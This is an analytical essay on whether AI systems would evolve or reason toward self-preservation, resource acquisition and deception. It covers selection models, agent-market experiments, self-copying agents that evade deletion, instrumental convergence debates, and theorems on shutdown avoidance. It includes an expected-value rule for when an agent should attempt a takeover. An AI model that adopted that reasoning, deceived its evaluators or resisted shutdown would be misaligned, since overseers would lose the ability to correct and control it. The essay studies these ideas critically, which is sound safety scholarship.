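Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about AI that "goes feral", meaning that it copies itself without human supervision. They expect that such systems would strive for dominance and resist being switched off if they competed for computing time and money over many generations. They don't expect this of AI that designs its own successors, because it would plan its evolution, and they associate selfishness with blind selection.

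The point about foresight seems incomplete. Foresight affects which successors a lineage produces, but rival lineages can still gain or lose resources depending on how those successors perform. A theory of self-designing AI has to include both foresight and competition between lineages.

### Harris's tree of programs

In April 2026, Harris built a theory of how AI systems that design their successors would evolve. In models of biological evolution, mutations are usually small, and later mutations can undo them. But an AI might design a successor that has almost nothing in common with it, and a lineage of ever more complex programs would almost never return to an earlier one. Harris therefore places all possible programs on an infinite tree. The first program is the root, and each program has a fixed probability of proposing each successor on the branches above it.

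Fitness in this model is the amount of computing resources people allocate to a program's descendants. One unit of a program with fitness 3 turns into three units of successors. People can set fitness based on a program's test results or their own impression of it, but they can't control which successors the program proposes.

Harris shows that fitness need not rise in this model and may even fall to zero. Suppose every program has only one possible successor, which is half as fit as its parent. Fitness then halves with each generation whatever people reward, because they have nothing better to choose from. An AI might design worse AIs because it can be good at the tasks people set without being good at designing programs.

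### The lineage exponent

Current fitness is a poor guide to which programs will have the most descendants. Suppose program A has fitness 3 and all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and all its descendants have fitness 2. If they start with one unit of computing each, A's lineage is three times as large as B's after one generation. B's lineage overtakes A's in the third generation, and after ten generations it has 512 units to A's 3.

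Harris calls his measure of long-run success the lineage exponent. It is the geometric mean, over more and more generations, of the lineage's average fitness f̄ in each one:

lineage exponent = limit of (f̄₀ × f̄₁ × … × f̄ₛ₋₁)^(1/s) as s grows

The product in brackets is the size of the lineage after s generations, starting from one unit. A's exponent is 1 and B's is 2. A program's descendants can never have a higher exponent than the program itself, because its lineage includes all of theirs. The exponent therefore describes a lineage's potential, and each branch has either the same exponent or a lower one.

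Some lineages have no exponent because the geometric mean of their fitness never converges. For example, if fitness switches between 1 and 2 in stretches that lengthen fast enough, the mean keeps rising and falling between those values. In such cases, Harris uses the highest and lowest values that the mean keeps approaching.

The same measure works for any trait, using the total amount of computing held by programs that have it. Harris's takeover criterion is that a trait's share of the population tends to 100% if its lower long-run growth rate exceeds the upper long-run growth rate of programs without it. To see why, suppose that the programs with the trait eventually always number more than b^t after t generations and the others fewer than a^t, where b is greater than a. Then

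share without the trait ≤ 1 / (1 + (b/a)^t)

which shrinks to zero. This extends the two-type calculation to growth rates that never stop fluctuating. If only the trait's upper rate is higher than the others' upper rate, it comes close to taking over again and again, but the other programs may keep coming back.

### A worked example

Harris illustrates this with a tree in which every program has two equally likely successors, one fitter than itself and one less fit by the same amount. The root has fitness 1, and fitness changes by 1/2 in the first generation, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on.

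| Generation | Fitness of programs | Average fitness | Share descended from the root's fitter successor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 1 | 0.5, 1.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.25, 0.75, 1.25, 1.75 | 1.25 | 75% |
| 3 | from 0.125 to 1.875 | 1.45 | 90% |
| 4 | from 0.0625 to 1.9375 | 1.55 | 96% |

A program's exponent here equals the highest fitness that its descendants can approach. For a program in generation t, this is its own fitness plus 1/2^t. The root's exponent is 2. Its fitter successor also has an exponent of 1.5 + 0.5 = 2, but the other has only 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so the fitter successor's lineage takes over. The same happens at every later fork. However many forks one counts from the root, almost every program eventually descends from the fitter successor at each of them. Average fitness therefore approaches 2, although no program ever reaches it.

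The program with fitness 1.25 in the second generation is fitter than the root and accounts for 37.5% of the population. Its exponent is only 1.5, so its share eventually falls to zero. With unlimited computing power, its lineage would still grow by about 50% a generation.

### Locked copies

Fitness rises in this example because half of all successors are improvements. Harris looks for weaker conditions that would apply to any tree. One is that every program has at least a fixed chance, η, of proposing a successor as fit as itself or fitter. The long-run geometric mean of average fitness is then at least η times the maximum that programs can reach, though average fitness can still rise and fall forever. For example, if the maximum is 10 and η is 20%, the geometric mean is at least 2.

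A much stronger result holds under a stronger condition, that every program has a probability of at least η of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and only ever produces more copies of itself. If fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the maximum reachable value. The share of programs whose fitness is within any given distance of that maximum, however small, tends to 100%.

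To prove this, suppose the maximum fitness is 10 and η is 10%, and consider the locked copies with fitness above 9.5. Once one exists, its line multiplies by more than 9.5 every generation and loses nothing to bad design. All the other programs together multiply by at most 9.5, because those with fitness of 9.5 or less can't exceed that rate, and any with higher fitness must be unlocked. An unlocked program can have a fitness of up to 10, but at least a tenth of its successors join the locked group, so it adds at most 9 to the rest. By the takeover criterion, the locked group takes over. The same argument works with 9.9 or 9.99 in place of 9.5.

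This theorem does prove convergence, and it holds however much foresight the programs use in choosing their successors. But the maximum is only the highest fitness reachable from the first program, and a different first program could lead to a lower one. The theorem also doesn't establish how many generations convergence takes. And fitness is whatever people reward. If they give computing power to the programs that best forecast the weather, the most successful programs will be good forecasters, which maximise growth only in the sense of getting the largest share of computing power.

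As another result, locked copies come to make up almost the whole population. Nearly all the programs then only reproduce themselves, whereas many people expect such systems to improve themselves endlessly.

The result fails if fitness has no limit. Each new program might be so much fitter than everything before it that its successors far outnumber all the earlier locked copies. If 10% of its successors are locked copies, 10% are further improvements and 80% don't work, the failures can make up nearly 80% of the population in every generation, even though average fitness grows without limit. Computing resources are finite, so this could not go on forever, but something similar might happen during a long burst of rapid improvement.

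### Usefulness and deception

The fittest programs may not be the most useful to people. Harris lets usefulness differ among programs of equal fitness, and assumes that average usefulness changes smoothly with fitness and stays within fixed limits. Then, with locked copies and limited fitness, the expected usefulness of the population converges to the average for programs of maximum fitness. That average could be high or low, depending on how well people choose what to reward.

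The limits on usefulness are essential because if a single failed program could do unlimited harm, failures might outweigh everything else, however rare they became. Harris also weights programs by their share of the population, which can hide a growing danger. If the population grows from a million programs to a trillion while the dangerous share falls from 1% to one in a million, the number of dangerous programs rises from 10,000 to a million.

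Harris then supposes that programs can gain computing both by being capable and by deceiving the people who evaluate them. He assumes that programs pass on the two traits independently and that the traits' contributions to fitness are added together. Under the same conditions as before, both traits converge to their maximum. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, an honest program of the highest capability has a fitness of 10, while an equally capable program that is maximally deceptive has 13. After 20 generations the deceptive line has grown about 190 times as much.

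This bears on the dispute over domestication. Boudry and Friederich consider the objection that an AI might hide its selfishness from its breeders, and reply that this objection assumes the selfishness it is meant to explain. Harris's result requires only that some programs mislead their evaluators, for whatever reason, and get more computing as a result, so it doesn't depend on an AI being selfish to start with.

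But Boudry and Friederich also point out that deception would have to build up over many generations without the breeders reacting. The evaluators in Harris's model never react, but real evaluators could punish deception. If a program gains 3 points when a lie works and loses 10 when people notice it, lying benefits the program on average only if people notice less than about 23% of the time. Above that rate, selection favours honesty, although it also favours any new kind of lie that people notice less often.

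Harris suggests allocating computing power by objective tests instead of human judgement. This would remove the reward for fooling people, though he accepts that programs could still evolve to exploit flaws in the tests. The approach would also be hard to apply to things like good advice, which no automatic test measures well.

### What the model leaves out

Harris's programs don't communicate, form alliances or adjust their designs in response to their rivals or to people. They also can't merge their code or borrow from one another, though Boudry and Friederich think both will be common in AI. A program's fitness never depends on which other programs exist. This rules out cases like the prisoner's dilemma, in which selection lowers average fitness, so we can't use the theory to predict whether rival lineages would waste resources fighting each other.

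The most important assumption for the convergence claim is that people control the computing power. If programs could earn or steal it, their fitness would be their success at getting more, and the locked-copy theorem would imply that selection favours the programs that gain resources fastest, provided its other conditions still held. So selection among self-designing AIs would favour growth for its own sake mainly when people had lost control of reproduction. In *Evolvable AI* (2026), Viktor Müller, Luc Steels and Eörs Szathmáry make a similar distinction between "breeder" scenarios, in which humans control reproduction, and "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment.

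### Selection among today's agents

AI agents already evolve when people set up the conditions. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) gave 20 agents the same arithmetic problem in each of 25 rounds. All ran on the same language model and differed only in their written instructions. Each started with 1,000 units of money and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded version of the instructions from one of the five most profitable agents.

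One market fined agents 500 units for a wrong answer, and accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. The other market did not fine mistakes but charged one unit for each token, the word fragments in which a language model writes. At first, the average agent used 309 tokens to earn 100 units, which put it on course for bankruptcy within five rounds. By the last round, agents used about half as many tokens, and their accuracy had fallen to 10%. Their instructions now included phrases like "Silence is mandatory". In eight of the ten runs of this market, all the surviving agents descended from a single founder.

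The agents didn't know the rules and received no feedback, so they could not have been scheming. The token market rewarded only brevity, but this model is much worse at arithmetic when it doesn't write out its working, so selecting for brevity ruined accuracy. In a third version, with no money and random replacement, accuracy rose from 38% to 67%. The rise was not statistically significant, but it suggests that rewording may itself favour careful instructions, which makes the collapse in the token market more striking.

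Pilgrim and colleagues ran the whole process themselves and used only one model, so their experiment can't show how agents would evolve outside it. But it does count against the idea that selection drives AI towards greater ability from any starting point, since two markets with the same starting instructions produced opposite results. The results also give people who find domestication reassuring a reason for caution, because a breeder who selects for one trait may get another that nobody wanted.

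Selection among agents may not settle on a single winner. *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated 512 users of AI assistants who tended to copy the choices of more successful users. With a small rate of random change, the population kept fluctuating around an attractor, and no type took over completely.

### Agents that copy themselves

A feral population would have to do its own copying. *Personality Self-Replicators* (2026), a post on LessWrong, argues that software like OpenClaw, which lets a language model work on a computer as a long-running agent, has made this much easier. Copying the model itself means moving a file of perhaps a terabyte, which its developer guards. But only about 50 kilobytes of text distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another. An agent could rent a server, install the free software and copy its text files there very quickly.

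Such agents would meet the conditions for selection. Their files vary, copies inherit them, and some agents would be better than others at staying online and paying their bills. They can also change their own files. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents*, a research group's guide to the agents it runs, describes how they install tools, fix bugs and write down what they learn. A copy would inherit those notes, so improvements would not have to come from random errors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) calls this Lamarckian evolution, after the biologist who believed that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives.

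But the post presents all this as a danger for the near future, and reports no case of agents spreading unsupervised. An agent needs money for its server and usually access to a commercial language model. Similarly, the Qβ RNA could multiply only while the experimenters supplied an enzyme. Hosting companies, model providers and payment services could all cut off such an agent, though agents that ran on freely available models would be harder to stop. According to the post, these agents are unlikely to threaten humanity's existence, but they resemble computer viruses, which are costly and hard to eradicate. Police from eight countries shut down the Emotet malware in 2021, for example, but it was spreading again within a year.

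Müller, Steels and Szathmáry are more worried because they think any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for traits that escape it, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn that evolving AI is like an invasive species*. Boudry disagrees about how close the danger is, but in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) he agrees that the debate about AI risk focuses too much on the threshold of human-level intelligence.

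The argument about control is sound if some variants can escape often enough. Suppose that 1,000 unauthorised agents are running, and that each month security teams delete 90% of the ordinary ones but only half of a rare evasive type, which starts with a single agent. Each survivor then becomes three agents, so the ordinary type shrinks by 70% a month while the evasive type grows by 50%. The total falls to about 10 after five months, which makes the deletions appear successful, but it passes 1,000 again in month 18, and by then every agent is evasive. If the teams could delete more than two-thirds of every type each month, all the agents would die out.

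## Why would agents with different goals seek survival and resources?

Evasive programs could spread by selection even if none of them wanted anything. The agent argument for convergence depends instead on what a single AI wants and how well it plans.

### The chess robot

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would share certain "drives", meaning tendencies that appear unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. His standard example, which he explained in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), is a robot that only wants to play chess.

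The robot would resist being switched off, even if nobody gave it a fear of death, because it can't play chess when it's off. It would also protect its goal. If somebody changed the goal to draughts, the robot's future self would neglect chess, which is a bad outcome by its current standards. Omohundro allowed a few exceptions. For instance, an agent might deliberately adopt a desire for revenge, even though acting on it would harm the agent, and show it to others to deter attacks.

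A chess-playing agent would have reason to improve itself, because with a better algorithm it would play every later game better. Omohundro also expected such an agent to remove inconsistencies in its preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could spend all his money travelling in circles. Markets and natural selection act only against weaknesses that some competitor currently exploits, but an agent that can inspect its own design could fix weaknesses before anyone finds them.

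Finally, more energy, matter and computing power would let the robot play more and better chess. To the robot, other people's ownership of these resources is just another obstacle. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), from Omohundro's website, lists "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder" as the ways to get them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned this into a general thesis. He first argued that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis), so a brilliant machine might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. He then argued that such a machine's instrumental goals would still be predictable (the instrumental convergence thesis). He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge, and people can pursue a goal without one, as most do when they file tax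 returns.

Bostrom's list is close to Omohundro's, with better technology added, but he was more careful about exceptions. He noted that an agent loses little by having inconsistent beliefs if it never meets anyone who exploits them through bets, and that intelligence takes resources to maintain. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after attaching itself to a rock for life, when it has less need for it.

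Bostrom argued that even a superintelligence without competitors would have reason to keep acquiring resources after it had enough computers to run its own mind. A single self-copying space probe could eventually settle a large part of the observable universe, so the agent would gain far more resources than it used. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use distant matter to defend the planet or to compute better ways of running it.

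### Growth as a means

A small calculation shows why agents with different goals might all grow. Suppose an agent has one factory and ten years, and that each factory can either build another factory or make 1,000 paperclips in a year. If the agent makes paperclips from the start, it ends up with 10,000. If it builds only factories for the first eight years, it will have 256, which can make 512,000 paperclips in the remaining two years. An agent that wanted staples would follow the same schedule, so the two agents would act identically for the first eight years.

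In the last two years, however, both agents stop growing and use the resources they have built up. The pure replicator never does this, because it has no use for its resources other than growth. An agent that wanted only 100 paperclips could make them in the first year without building any factories. So an agent pursues instrumental growth only as long as waiting serves its final goal.

### Thorstad's three claims

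The philosopher David Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks that discussions of Bostrom's thesis run together claims of very different strength. He separates three of them:

- **Goal Realization:** some things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for many goals and in many situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
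- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** many would be likely to pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Bostrom argues that survival and resources would help agents achieve a wide range of goals, and infers that many agents are likely to seek them. Thorstad objects that money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. And people who do want more money rarely want to rule the world.

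The argument that agents will drive maximal growth needs something about as strong as the third claim. An agent that buys a few extra servers and then stops has pursued resources, but it won't grow to make up most of the world.

### Do resources help with almost any goal?

In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin argues that the claim that agents with different goals would seek survival and resources is incomplete, even though it seems obvious. The natural view is that an action promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Sharadin argues that the claim must therefore specify which alternative makes success less likely than gathering resources does.

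Sharadin concludes that an action promotes a goal only in comparison with a particular alternative, not a fixed baseline such as doing nothing. He imagines a job applicant who will get the job as long as he does nothing, because any further contact would annoy the employer. Doing nothing clearly promotes the applicant's goal, yet it can't make success more likely than doing nothing does. Sharadin finds similar problems with other fixed baselines. In a different case, if the applicant would get the job by writing to the head of department or the dean, but not by writing to the college president, then writing to the head promotes his goal compared with writing to the president, but not compared with writing to the dean.

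Gathering vast resources may be better than doing nothing but worse than pursuing the goal directly. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow gives the example, in *Instrumental Divergence*, of an AI that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Building better technology first would only delay the delivery.

 

Sharadin concludes that instrumental convergence arguments give us no reason to be scared. That seems right for goals that an agent can finish, such as delivering milk, but it goes too far for open-ended ones, such as calculating the digits of pi. Success at a goal like that depends on how much the agent achieves, and taking over more computers could achieve more than almost any alternative.

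Defining power too broadly makes the first claim trivial. Gallow remarks that the ability to get what one wants without giving anything up is obviously useful, but so are free birthday candles. Needing some resources is also different from seeking power. A refrigerator needs electricity and an occasional new part, but it would gain nothing from controlling the power station.

### Would agents pursue them?

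Gallow's main objection to inferring that agents will pursue whatever is useful to them is that this ignores the downsides of pursuing it. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his goals, but he doesn't try to become one, because he values his time more and would probably fail. One could reply that a superintelligence could acquire wealth with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply assumes knowledge of the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to rule out.

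He then tests the thesis with decision theory. He imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, with desires drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices she would probably make. He finds that Sia tends to leave less to chance, to avoid changes to her desires and to prefer choices that give her more choices later. He finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources.

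A bias here means only that Sia picks an option more often than she would by choosing at random. Suppose one of her three options leads to a guaranteed outcome, and each of the other two is a coin toss between two further outcomes. If her liking for each of the five outcomes is an independent random number between 0 and 1, she prefers the guaranteed outcome about 38% of the time, compared with 33% for a random choice. The value of a coin toss is the average of two numbers, so it is less likely to be very high or very low.

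The bias towards options that leave more choices for later can be larger. If one door leads to a single outcome and another lets Sia choose among three others, she takes the second door 75% of the time, since her favourite of the four is equally likely to be any of them. But this differs from a bias towards staying alive, because the world goes on after Sia's death, and with random desires she may like that world better than the ones she could bring about by surviving.

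These results may be weak because Gallow draws Sia's desires at random, assuming that how much she likes one possible world is independent of how much she likes another. If ten worlds contain from one to ten million paperclips, the chance that she ranks them in order, from fewest to most, is one in 3.6 million. Real agents usually value similar worlds similarly, and an agent that wants some paperclips often wants more. Such agents have much more use for resources than Sia does. However, anyone who rejects this assumption has to explain which desires AI systems will have, and Gallow notes that training an AI for a task may make it more likely to want to do that task.

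### The timing problem

Gallow agrees with Bostrom about goal preservation, although he found only a modest effect. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025), Rhyss Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler deny that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.

An agent is instrumentally irrational if it has a goal and fails to take the necessary means to it. On this argument, a robot that plays chess until it abandons the goal of playing does not fail by its own standards, because it never has the goal without pursuing it.

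The argument is convincing for goals that simply fade, but it seems weaker when an agent can foresee the change. Suppose that at nine o'clock the robot can agree to an update that will make it prefer draughts from ten. At nine it still wants chess, and it expects the update to lead to thousands fewer chess games, so agreeing looks like an ordinary failure to pursue its goal. If Southan, Ward and Semler are right even in this case, an AI could let people correct its goals without being irrational, though it might still resist for other reasons.

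### Why power often has no ranking

Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends more of Bostrom's thesis than Gallow does. Like Gallow, Tarsney considers agents with random goals. He defines an agent's power by the range of probability distributions over outcomes that it can bring about. If one position offers everything another does and more, such an agent is more likely to choose it. If that position also widens the range in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it.

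Survival usually fits this pattern, because a living agent can usually produce the same result as a dead one by doing nothing, and can do other things as well. Free information fits too, since an agent can always ignore it. Tarsney admits that resources fit more loosely. The disagreement with Gallow is largely about what an agent gives up by keeping its options open, since an agent that wants not to exist can't get what it wants by staying alive and doing nothing.

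Tarsney proves that when choices involve trade-offs, as most real ones do, no measure of power can always predict what a random agent will do. For example, an agent might face ten possible outcomes and have to choose between two positions. In the first, it can rule out one outcome, which leaves the other nine equally likely. In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 25%, which leaves each of the others at about 8%.

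| Agent | Chance of a good outcome in the first position | Chance of a good outcome in the second position |
|---|---|---|
| Likes nine of the ten outcomes | 100% | 92% |
| Likes only one of the ten | 11% | 25% |

An agent that is satisfied with every outcome but one wants to prevent that outcome, while an agent that is satisfied with only one outcome wants a better chance of reaching it. Neither position is simply more powerful, so predicting which one an agent will choose requires knowing something about its goals.

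This matters less for an agent that could gain near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome with near-certainty. Almost every agent in Tarsney's model would value such power highly, whatever its goals. But he thinks the thesis may predict little about how future AIs behave if they live among many others of similar strength, as people do now. Seeking power in such a world is risky and rules out attractive alternatives, like a quiet life.

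### Would agents go to catastrophic lengths?

A common argument for Thorstad's third claim is that people will build misaligned AI, meaning AI with goals people would not want it to have, and that such AI would take power from them. Thorstad replies that slight misalignment is likely but harmless. For example, an AI that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned. To threaten humanity, an AI would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so strongly that it outweighed everything people might lose.

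The usual evidence comes from training failures. When researchers rewarded an agent for leaving few visibly dry tomato plants, it put a bucket over its head. Another agent, which had learned to open chests with keys, kept collecting keys and ignored the chests. Thorstad answers that these were very simple systems, and that modern language models understand what people mean. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model he calls far from the best, to imagine it was a superintelligence whose only goal was to cure cancer quickly. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave the right moral reasons.

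The refusal shows that the model understands the moral objection. It is weaker evidence of what the model would do, since a fraudster can also explain why fraud is wrong, and Bostrom never assumed that a dangerous AI would misunderstand people. How AI systems act when given real tools and a task is better evidence than how they answer hypothetical questions. Thorstad has a stronger argument when he says that no known case of a goal going wrong in training comes close to the degree his third claim requires.

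### When seizing power pays

The American philosopher Joe Carlsmith has given one of the most detailed defences of the worry that AIs will seek power. He once wrote that power is useful for accomplishing objectives "almost by definition", but he doesn't infer that every agent will try to seize it. *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025) treats this as a question of incentives. Whether an agent tries depends on how well it expects to do without seizing power, how much better it would do if it succeeded, how likely success is, how bad failure would be and how strongly it objects to the means.

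Leaving such objections aside for now, an agent that maximises expected value should attempt a takeover if

chance of success > (value of ordinary work − value of failure) / (value of success − value of failure)

Suppose ordinary work produces 100 paperclips, a successful takeover produces 100 million, and a failed one leaves the agent with a single paperclip. The chance of success the agent needs to justify attempting a takeover depends on how it values different quantities of paperclips.

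| What the agent values | Ordinary work | Success | Failure | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Having at least 100 paperclips | 0.999 | 1 | 0 | 99.9% |
| Each tenfold increase equally | 2 | 8 | 0 | 25% |
| Every paperclip equally | 100 | 100 million | 1 | about 1 in a million |

The first agent's goal is capped at 100 paperclips, and it is already 99.9% sure of reaching that number by ordinary work. A takeover can therefore raise its chance of success by at most 0.1 percentage points, and almost any risk of failure outweighs that gain. The third agent's goal has no cap, so a takeover is worth attempting even if it is very likely to fail.

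A dislike of taking power also affects the two agents very differently. If the first agent dislikes it even slightly, by 0.01 on its scale, no chance of success is high enough to make it try. If the third dislikes it as much as losing 10,000 paperclips, a chance of about 1 in 10,000 is still enough. To stop the third agent, the dislike would have to be absolute or grow with the size of the prize.

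Putting a ceiling on an agent's goal doesn't guarantee safety, though. Bostrom considers an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could recount them, then build better instruments to check the count. Each check would add less certainty than the last, but if the agent faced no penalty for using resources and had nothing better to do, it would never have a reason to stop. To prevent this, designers would have to penalize it for using resources or let it stop once it was confident enough that it had succeeded.

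The agent's time horizon also matters. A takeover that takes ten years to produce any benefit is worthless to an agent that cares only about this week's output. But caring less about the distant future doesn't necessarily stop an expansion once it has begun. Bostrom points out that an agent that discounts the benefits of launching a probe in 100 million years would discount the downsides by the same factor.

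The instrumental convergence argument is therefore strong for agents with open-ended, long-term goals and a realistic chance of gaining overwhelming power, but much weaker for agents with limited goals or strong competitors. Carlsmith's framework also explains why an AI might behave well for years and then stop behaving well, since its chance of gaining power could rise while its goals stayed the same.

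Tarsney adds that one agent's power doesn't have to reduce anyone else's. For example, if everyone in a group of friends would accept whatever pizza another suggested, each of them has complete power over the order. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way, which is likely if one of them wants all the matter it can reach.

The convergence claim might hold even if there are few such agents. If one AI in a thousand had an open-ended goal and nobody restrained it, it could outgrow the other 999, just as the faster type did from a small initial share. This argument relies on selection among agents as well as on their reasoning, and it fails if the others notice the expansion early and are strong enough to stop it.

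## What do the mathematical theorems about power-seeking prove?

Gallow and Tarsney asked what agents with random goals would probably choose. Other researchers have asked the same question in the mathematical framework that AI developers use to train agents by reward, and their results sound more alarming. The best-known result is in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019). Almost every word in that title is a technical term, and how worrying the result is depends on what those terms mean.

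### Markov decision problems

A Markov decision problem describes a world as a set of states and gives an agent a choice of actions in each. The probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and the chosen action. Every state has a reward, a number the agent receives whenever it is in that state.

Suppose a robot stands in a hall. It can press its off switch, which permanently puts it in a state called "off", or step into a corridor. The corridor leads to a kitchen, a library and a workshop, and once the robot enters one of these rooms, it stays there forever.

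A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "go into the corridor, then into the library". Each policy's total is the sum of the rewards it would collect, usually with less weight on later ones, as Blume and Easley's investors give less weight to later consumption. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. The optimal policy is the one with the highest total. As γ approaches 1, the agent becomes so patient that its choice depends almost entirely on its long-run average reward, and the robot's single step in the corridor hardly matters.

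### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They treat each way of assigning rewards to states as a goal, and write V(s) for the highest total that an agent starting in state s could collect under that goal. Then

power of s = (1 − γ)/γ × average over goals of [V(s) − R(s)]

The formula subtracts R(s), the reward of s itself, because an agent already in s cannot control that reward. The factor in front turns the total into a reward per step.

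Suppose the rewards are independent random numbers between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. Once the robot is off it can only stay off, so its power there is the average of one such number, 1/2. From the corridor it can pick the best of three rooms, so its power there is the average of the highest of three such numbers, 3/4. With n rooms its power would be n/(n + 1).

These figures depend on which goals are included in the average. If the only goal were to be off, the off state would be the most powerful.

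### What "most" goals favour

Turner and colleagues take any goal, rearrange its rewards among the states in every possible way, and count how many of these permutations make each option the best one. This way, they don't have to choose a list of goals.

The proof works by pairing goals. Suppose a robot must choose between a wing with two rooms, worth 9 and 2, and a wing with three rooms, worth 5, 4 and 1. It prefers the smaller wing, which has the room worth 9. If the 9 and 2 are swapped with the 5 and 4, the larger wing has the room worth 9, and the robot prefers that wing instead. The same swap turns every goal that favours the smaller wing into one that favours the larger, and no two goals turn into the same one. At least as many goals therefore favour the larger wing as favour the smaller.

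This reasoning applies whenever every future available from one position would also be available from another if some states were relabelled. It implies that positions with more options, in this sense, tend to have more power, and that moves keeping more options open tend to be optimal.

The second result holds only if the two moves lead to separate parts of the world. Suppose three rooms stand in a row, with one-way doors from the first to the second and from the second to the third, and the robot can enter either of the first two from outside. The first room gives it a power of 3/4, because all three rooms are still available, while the second gives it only 2/3. But a patient robot enters the first room only if its goal is to stay there, which happens one time in three. Otherwise, going through the first room only delays it. Turner and colleagues use an example with the same figures to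 show that it isn't true by definition that optimal policies seek power.

In the hall, the robot has four possible end states, one of which is being off. If their rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, the chance that being off is best for a patient robot is one in four, the same as the chance that Gallow's Sia takes the door with a single outcome. With n other end states, the chance that being off is best is one in n + 1. Counting permutations gives the same answer, since four different rewards can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and being off gets the highest reward in six of them.

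Turner and colleagues apply this to the video game Pac-Man. If a ghost catches the player, the game is over, whereas a player who stays alive can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most ways of assigning rewards therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's real scoring. They conclude that very patient optimal agents would generally stop people from deactivating them if they could. Patience matters because a robot that cared only about its next step would compare being off with being in the corridor, and would prefer being off under half of the ways of assigning rewards.

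### Dreamland

Thorstad uses the same kind of counting to reach the opposite conclusion. He replaces the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the robot can move between freely but never leave. The only activity there is harmless and internal, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 997 states and the robot can remain in any of them, the best of the 1,000 end states is in Dreamland 99.7% of the time. So most goals would lead the robot to enter Dreamland and stay there.

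Defenders of the theorem could accept this, but then offering AI systems a Dreamland would easily remove the danger. Or they could object that an intelligent agent would see that all these states are much alike and value them similarly. Thorstad sympathises with this objection but points out that it gives up the counting on which the shutdown result relies.

A better reply is that an agent with enough resources could build its own Dreamland. Staying outside would then give it everything Dreamland offers and more. This might be true of a very capable AI, but it doesn't fix the problem with counting outcomes. Suppose the robot can choose which of ten digits its screen will show while it is off. There are now ten ways to be off and three rooms, so being off is best 77% of the time, though nobody would expect the screen to make robots more inclined to switch off. The calculation gives the difference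 between two digits as much weight as the difference between being off and being in the library. Gallow's random desires have the same weakness.

Dreamland therefore refutes the claim that we can tell by counting states how likely an AI is to resist shutdown. It doesn't affect Omohundro's simpler argument about the chess robot, which doesn't rely on a theorem.

### Goals that fit the training

Thorstad next objects that an agent acts on the goal it has, regardless of what permutations of that goal would favour. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her, which he values at 1, −100, −150 and −500. Of the 24 ways to arrange those numbers, 18 make a crime the best option, but this doesn't make him lucky to be honest, because his upbringing and capacity to learn made most of the other arrangements very unlikely. Adding more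 crimes to the list wouldn't change that.

Training could do the same for an AI. Suppose developers make each of the six arrangements that favour shutdown 100 times as likely as each of the other 18. The robot then switches itself off 97% of the time, even though only 6 of the 24 arrangements favour it. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, calls this problem "designer neutrality", since the theorems assume almost nothing about what designers will do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count weights every permutation equally and that designers try to choose good rewards, but they suspect that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to find.

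Defenders also answer that developers can't install a goal directly. Developers can only reward behaviour, and many goals may fit the same behaviour. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) turns this answer into a theorem. It considers the set of all goals under which everything the agent does in training would be optimal. Its example is CoinRun, a video game in which an agent learned to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. The goals of getting the coin and reaching the end both fit that training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

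Krakovna and Kramar then model a trained agent in a new situation where it can shut down. The agent collects the reward for shutting down only once, but it can revisit some other states repeatedly. With a discount factor γ of 0.9, a state worth 2 at every step is worth 20 in total, more than a shutdown worth 10. For any goal that fits the training and favours shutdown, swapping the reward for shutdown with that of a state the agent can keep revisiting produces a goal that favours staying on. The new goal still fits the training, because neither state appeared in it. With n such revisitable states, at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit the training favour avoiding shutdown, which is at least 75% for n = 3.

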